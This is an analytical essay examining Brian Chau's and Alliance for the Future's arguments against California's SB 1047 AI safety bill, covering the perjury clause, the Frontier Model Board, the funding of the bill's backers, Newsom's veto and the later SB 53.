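The warning about jail came from the words "under penalty of perjury". Chamber of Progress pointed out that perjury is a felony in California and carries a sentence of up to four years. Chau quoted the Senate Appropriations Committee as expecting "hundreds of thousands of dollars to counties for increased incarceration costs". Ball cited the same committee analysis as a sign that California was preparing to make AI development a crime.

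The estimate is poor evidence for that. A California bill that requires a new sworn statement expands the crime of perjury, so the legislature's analysts have to consider what it might cost counties to jail people for it, whether or not anyone expects a conviction.

Opponents made several versions of the claim. a16z's *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha* made the mildest, warning that misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the agency could lead to jail, which is accurate if the misrepresentation is deliberate. Chau wrote that the bill would "incarcerate developers who fail to predict how their AI models will be used". The start-up investor Y Combinator said much the same in a letter organised for founders. AFTF went furthest, referring to the "thoughtcrime of doing AI research".

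Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, called the Y Combinator version a scare tactic. He wrote that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, and that the same rule applies to a tax return or a driver's licence application. "Incorrect predictions about a model's performance are not perjury," he wrote. Lovely, in *Lies and deception*, called Y Combinator's claim "flatly untrue". Brookings used AFTF's sentence, without naming AFTF, as its most extreme example of how critics had misrepresented the perjury clause. It added that prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges and win even more rarely, because they have to prove intent.

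Two details of the bill support Wiener. Under the 5 June text, developers who made an honest mistake about the exemption counted as having complied if they reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped using the model until it met the other requirements. The annual certification also needed a senior executive's signature. A researcher who trained a model or put it online would not normally have signed anything, so it is hard to see how the research itself could have led to a perjury charge.

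The more serious worry was that prosecutors might decide arbitrarily which mistakes were honest, which Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 1047 is a troubling development for AI governance* argued would make developers timid. A jury would have had the final word, but a criminal investigation can damage a company even if nobody is convicted. "Reasonable assurance" was also a vague standard to swear to, though this would usually have helped the defence, because it is difficult to prove that someone knew a vague statement was false. The clause was meant for executives who certified a model after their company's own testers had told them it was dangerous, and they were the people most at risk.

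In August Wiener removed the perjury penalty, the Los Angeles Times reported. According to Brookings, California's ordinary civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the government replaced it. Brookings doubted that the change would matter much in practice, because perjury convictions are so rare. Chau welcomed the change but described the earlier bill as "arresting researchers for publishing open source models", and complained that Wiener had denied this. Wiener was right to deny it, since the bill had never made publishing a model a crime.

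### "Eliminated in name only"

The same amendments abolished the Frontier Model Division. Chau called this a deception, writing that Wiener had renamed the Division the "Board of Frontier Models", so that it was "eliminated in name only". Ball, whose analysis Chau recommended, wrote in Hyperdimensional that the Division "still exists in all but name".

The Board had been in the bill since June as a separate body that supervised the Division, and the July text describes both. In August Wiener abolished the Division, kept the Board and enlarged it from five members to nine. The table compares the July text with the final text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

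| Power or task | Frontier Model Division, July 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Computing thresholds | Sets them by regulation from 2027 | Government Operations Agency sets them; the Board must approve |
| Safety guidance | Issues it; developers must consider it | The agency issues it; the Board must approve; developers must consider it |
| Audits of developers | Issues guidance on best practice | The agency makes binding rules; the Board must approve |
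| Developers' statements of compliance | Receives them, under penalty of perjury | The attorney general receives them, with no perjury clause |
| Reports of safety incidents | Receives them and publishes them without names | The attorney general receives them |
| Advice to the attorney general on violations | Yes | None |
| Fees from developers | Yes, up to the cost of running the Division | None |
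| Draft jury instructions | Yes | None |
| Advice on AI emergencies | Yes | None |
| Advisory committee on open models | Appoints one | None, but one Board seat is for the open-source community |
| Power to sue developers | None | None |

Chau's description, "in name only", is therefore wrong. The fees disappeared, along with the jury instructions and the advice to the attorney general, which had given the Division its influence over lawsuits. Developers would have sent their paperwork directly to the attorney general, who could already sue them.

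Ball's version is closer to the truth because he was thinking mainly of rule-making, and most of that survived. He expected the guidance to become rules in practice, whatever its legal status. Mowshowitz correctly replied that the guidance was not mandatory, but a company that ignored it would have had trouble persuading a jury that it had taken reasonable care. The state even gained power over audits. The Division could only have recommended how to conduct them, but the agency's rules would have been binding, and the audits would have started in 2026 instead of 2028.

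Ball was mistaken about who would write the guidance. The Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency, was to write it, and the Board could only approve or reject it. The guidance also had to be consistent with guidance from two federal bodies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute.

The Board's membership does not fit Chau's warning about "unelected decels" either. Its members would have been unelected, like those of most state boards, but only one of the nine seats was for an expert in AI safety. Other seats were for people from the AI industry and the open-source community, academics, and specialists in weapons and cybersecurity. Members could not have had a financial interest in any company the Board regulated. The governor would have appointed five of the nine, so Newsom, who vetoed the bill, would have chosen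 the first majority.

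## The bill's backers and the governor's veto

Chau's case against SB 1047 was partly about the people behind it. He told readers of From the New World that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had written the bill, and linked CAIS to three rich donors: Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX; Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. He also called CAIS extremist and its concerns baseless. The claim about donors is the best supported of these, although it is also the least relevant to what the bill would have done.

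### Who wrote the bill

The bill's three sponsors were the CAIS Action Fund, which is CAIS's lobbying arm; Encode Justice, a youth group that campaigns on AI; and Economic Security California Action, a progressive nonprofit. The bill would also have set up CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. The blog Astral Codex Ten, whose account of the fight relies on anonymous supporters of the bill, credits Economic Security California Action with the idea for the cluster.

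Pirate Wires, an online publication about technology and politics, argued in July 2024 that the Action Fund had written the bill "in all but name". Its evidence came mostly from a podcast interview with Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's lawyer. Calvin said Wiener had published a statement of intent in 2023 and then asked the sponsors for help "fleshing that out". He said the sponsors gave technical advice while Wiener and his staff "made the final call".

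These accounts are compatible, because California sponsors often draft text that a legislator then accepts or rejects. CAIS probably contributed heavily to the first version. But by August the Assembly committee had removed the limited duty exemption and Wiener had adopted several of Anthropic's amendments, so "written by" CAIS is a poor description of the bill that reached Newsom.

The bill also gained supporters who had little to do with CAIS, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the editorial board of the Los Angeles Times. The newspaper also reported that more than 125 people in entertainment had signed a letter urging Newsom to approve the bill. Dean Ball thought the actors knew little about catastrophic risk and simply disliked AI. If so, their support is no evidence that the risks were real, but it still contradicts Chau's claim in August that the bill served "only AI Doom's billionaire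 donors". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more guarded, telling Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs but that the company was not certain.

### The donors

Pirate Wires reported that CAIS had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation funded by Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. FTX's bankruptcy lawyers told a court in October 2023 that Bankman-Fried's exchange had paid CAIS $6.5 million in 2022. Chau wrote only that CAIS was "linked" to Tallinn and gave no figure.

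When Chau called CAIS "SBF-funded" in June 2024, he was right about its past funding. But FTX had collapsed in November 2022, and Bankman-Fried was in jail by the time Wiener introduced SB 1047 more than a year later. Mentioning him made CAIS look bad but didn't inform readers about the bill.

An organisation's funding helps to explain which problems it works on and can be a reason to look for private gain. All three donors had invested in Anthropic. Safety rules can protect an established company from smaller rivals, so these investments are a better reason for suspicion than the one Chau gave. But the bill would have regulated Anthropic itself, and Anthropic pressed Wiener to weaken it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, although they could have expected the same protection from rivals.

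The funding behind the bill's backers does not determine whether a clause is workable or a danger is real, and the same is true of its opponents. Astral Codex Ten pointed out that a16z, a leading opponent, had backed Fei-Fei Li's start-up, but Li's warning about a kill switch was out of date regardless of who her investors were.

The argument about donors has continued since the veto. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, had blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex", again naming Bankman-Fried and Moskovitz. Opponents of AI regulation have wealthy donors too. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that a political fund opposed to regulation started with more than $100 million from a16z, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, and that funds favouring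 AI safety have since become major spenders.

### Gray Swan

Pirate Wires, rather than Chau, made the most specific accusation about money. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company selling AI safety tools. It launched publicly on 16 July 2024, two weeks after Hendrycks testified for the bill. Pirate Wires argued that developers would need such tools to comply, so Hendrycks could profit from a market he had helped create. He replied that the bill's audits would only check whether a company had done what it promised, and that Gray Swan did not plan to offer them. Pirate Wires answered that the auditors would still need data from tools like Gray Swan's.

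On 25 July Gray Swan (2024) said that it took no position on SB 1047 and would not design products for the bill's audits. It also announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. Astral Codex Ten valued the shares at about $20 million.

Hendrycks had a conflict of interest while he held the shares, because a law that makes large developers test their models is good for a company that sells testing tools. But Pirate Wires did not show that the conflict had affected any clause of the bill, and Hendrycks gave up the stake a month before the final votes.

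### "Extremist" and "baseless"

Chau called CAIS "an extremist organization" because, he wrote, it believed that AI research was likely to cause human extinction. CAIS's best-known statement, from May 2023, is milder. It says the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and gives no probability. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so calling its signers extremists would include executives whose companies opposed SB 1047.

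After the veto, Chau quoted the journalist Timothy Lee, who reported that Hendrycks put the chance of catastrophe at 80 percent. That is unusually high even among researchers, whose median estimate was 5 percent in a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts. But Chau also concluded that the bill was designed to harm AI research "instead of focusing on malicious use". That does not follow, because most of the critical harms the bill listed, such as weapons of mass destruction and attacks on infrastructure, were malicious uses.

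He also wrote that both national parties rejected the ideology behind the bill. Many politicians in both parties opposed the bill, but voters were more supportive. Astral Codex Ten cites a poll, worded jointly by supporters and opponents, in which Californians favoured the bill by 62 percent to 25, with strong support from both Republicans and Democrats.

In August Chau dismissed the bill's purpose as the "baseless, non-empirical concerns" of billionaires. He quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren, who had written more cautiously that there was "little evidentiary basis" for it. That criticism was fair in 2024, since nobody had used an AI model to cause anything close to a critical harm. But the bill was about models larger than any that existed, so the case for it had to rely partly on forecasts. Chau also relied on a forecast when he warned how many models the bill would cover in four years.

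Evidence that AI could help carry out cyberattacks has since become much stronger. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, wrote in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it had tested the first model able to complete expert-level cyber tasks. In October 2026 security experts using AI found two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about two-thirds of the web, and several European governments shut down websites while fixing the flaws. Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The Power Grab of the AI Doomers*, wrote that the result might have been far worse if criminals using AI had found them first. Neither finding proves that a model could cause $500 million of damage to a real power company, but together they make it untenable to call this part of the bill "baseless".

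Like Chau, Weiss-Blatt attacks people who fear that AI could cause human extinction, but accepts that it presents "clear and present dangers" in cybercrime. The evidence on extinction is much less settled than the evidence on cybercrime, but the bill did not depend on it. A blackout or an epidemic would have met the bill's definition of critical harm without threatening humanity's survival.

### Newsom's reasons

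In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) first objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Chau had made almost the opposite complaint, that the bill would reach more and more companies. They agreed only on the risk to innovation, which Newsom mentioned in the same passage.

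Zvi Mowshowitz did not believe this was Newsom's real reason. He pointed out that Newsom had worried a few weeks earlier about the bill's "chilling effect", and argued that a wider bill would have been even more likely to get a veto. The point about small models, which the Assembly committee had also raised, was reasonable, but it is a reason to add rules for small models rather than to leave large ones without any.

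Newsom next objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This focus on use comes closer to Chau's view that the law should deal with harmful acts instead of the technology. But Chau wanted to punish criminals, while Newsom's reasoning could justify rules for every hospital, bank or start-up that used AI for important decisions, including many that SB 1047 would have left alone.

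Ball pointed to an existing California rule that requires companies seeking state contracts to document all their uses of generative AI, and feared that lawmakers would extend this approach to the whole economy. Mowshowitz agreed, and added that such rules would do little against the worst risks, because a terrorist who downloaded a capable published model would not obey a rule about approved uses.

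Newsom and Chau agreed most closely on the need for evidence. Newsom wrote that any California law "must be based on empirical evidence and science" and should follow from an analysis of how AI systems were developing. Chau put that sentence first among his key quotations after the veto. He left out the passages in which Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, called for safety protocols, and disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve". Newsom also thought California might have to act alone if Congress did not, whereas Lofgren, whom Chau had quoted with approval, wanted to leave catastrophic risks to the federal government.

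Newsom did not mention open models, derivative models or liability for what other people do, which were central to Chau's campaign. Chau did not mention this omission in his post on the veto. He noted that Newsom had signed 17 other AI bills that month, returned to his argument about modified models, and linked to a post on X with the words "Crisis averted".

Wiener replied in a press release, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. He complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and that the governor's office had not raised these points in time to change the text. He called the suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", since leading AI researchers had helped to shape it. Their involvement shows that experts took the risks seriously, but it isn't the analysis of AI's development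 that Newsom had asked for. Wiener's more practical point was that the veto left companies with voluntary commitments that nobody could enforce.

### Whether Chau made a difference

Other opponents had much better access to Newsom. Earlier in September he told the Los Angeles Times that a decision on a bill like this could depend on "who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they were. Astral Codex Ten says Conway, a close ally who gave $200,000 to help Newsom survive a 2021 recall election, lobbied against the bill. It also lists the investors Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan among the influential opponents. Its sources were on the losing side and had reason to blame the governor's friends, so their account of his motives calls for some caution. Even so, people who could telephone the governor were more likely to influence him than a newsletter was.

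Nancy Pelosi and the House Democrats gave Newsom, a fellow Democrat, political cover for the veto. Both Pelosi and the members of Congress who wrote to Newsom cited an article by Li, so Li's argument can be traced from the press to the governor. Nobody has traced a similar path for Chau, who was quoting Lofgren by August. After the veto, Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* reported that Pelosi, Google and OpenAI had thanked Newsom. Newsom announced that he would work with Li on future rules.

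Chau's arguments could have reached Newsom through other people, but it would be hard to tell, because many groups made the same ones. The AI Alliance, an industry group that promotes open AI development, had publicly objected to the bill's burden on open-source developers in May, before Chau's main post. Chau may have helped rally people in technology who already disliked the bill, and he signed the letter asking for a veto, along with many others, but nothing in the public record suggests that he changed the outcome.

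### SB 53

Newsom signed Wiener's narrower bill, SB 53, a year to the day after the veto. The California Governor's Office, in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), presented it as a way to build public trust while encouraging innovation. The bill followed a report by a working group that Newsom had set up, with Li among its leaders. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, the group's recommendations mostly matched the policies Newsom had vetoed but did not seriously discuss liability.

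Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill again. The Secure AI Project replaced CAIS's lobbying arm as the third sponsor, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Anthropic endorsed the final version, and OpenAI and Google did not oppose it, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*.

The table compares Chau's main objections with SB 53. Its description of the law comes from *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025). Singer was a lead writer of the working group's report.

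| What Chau opposed in SB 1047 | What SB 53 does |
|---|---|
| Liability for harm that others do with a model | Drops it; large developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation of the law's own duties |
| A threshold based on computing power | Keeps 10^26 FLOP, but limits most duties to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| A new state body for frontier models | Drops it; incident reports go to the existing Office of Emergency Services |
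| Safety plans and reports | Keeps them; large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents |

SB 53 also does not require a shutdown capability or identity checks on customers of computing clusters, and legislators removed a requirement for outside audits before it passed. A large company that publishes an open model must explain how it assessed the risks, but SB 53 does not make it liable for what others later do with the model. That meets Chau's main objection to SB 1047, although an injured person could still sue under ordinary negligence law.

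SB 53 also makes Newsom's first reason for the veto harder to accept. It still applies only to very large models and takes no more account of the setting in which people use them than SB 1047 did. Its revenue test exempts smaller companies from most duties even when they train a model above the threshold. If the danger of small models had decided the veto in 2024, he should have had the same objection in 2025. The removal of liability and the lighter duties explain his change of mind better.

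### Chau and AFTF after the veto

Chau does not appear to have published anything on SB 53. Two months after the veto, Chau (2024) turned to a broader theme in *America's Growth Addiction*, describing an America split between an "overengineered bureaucracy" and a rebellious culture of founders, engineers and independent journalists. Khan (2025) introduced him as AFTF's executive director on a podcast in late January 2025, where Chau still argued that larger models were bringing diminishing returns. He had left AFTF by March 2026.

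AFTF turned to Congress in May 2025, when it asked the Senate to keep a budget bill clause that would have paused new state laws on AI (Alliance for the Future, 2025). The Senate removed the clause, and Alliance for the Future's *After Reconciliation* called the removal a serious loss for American innovation. AFTF tried again in January 2026, when its senior fellow Neil Siefring signed Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026), which supported a temporary federal override of state AI laws.

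In *Why We Signed the Coalition Letter on Federal AI Preemption*, AFTF argued that conflicting state rules favour large companies, which can afford the lawyers. Chau had made a similar argument about start-ups against SB 1047. It is stronger when applied to fifty states, because a small company selling software nationwide could face many different laws, whereas SB 1047 exempted small companies. But a pause would have blocked new state protections before Congress had agreed on any of its own, and Newsom had cited the lack of federal action as a reason for California to go ahead.

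By June 2026 Congress had before it several proposals for a national standard, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). One of them, the Great American AI Act, came from Democrat Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican whom Chau had named as an opponent of SB 1047.
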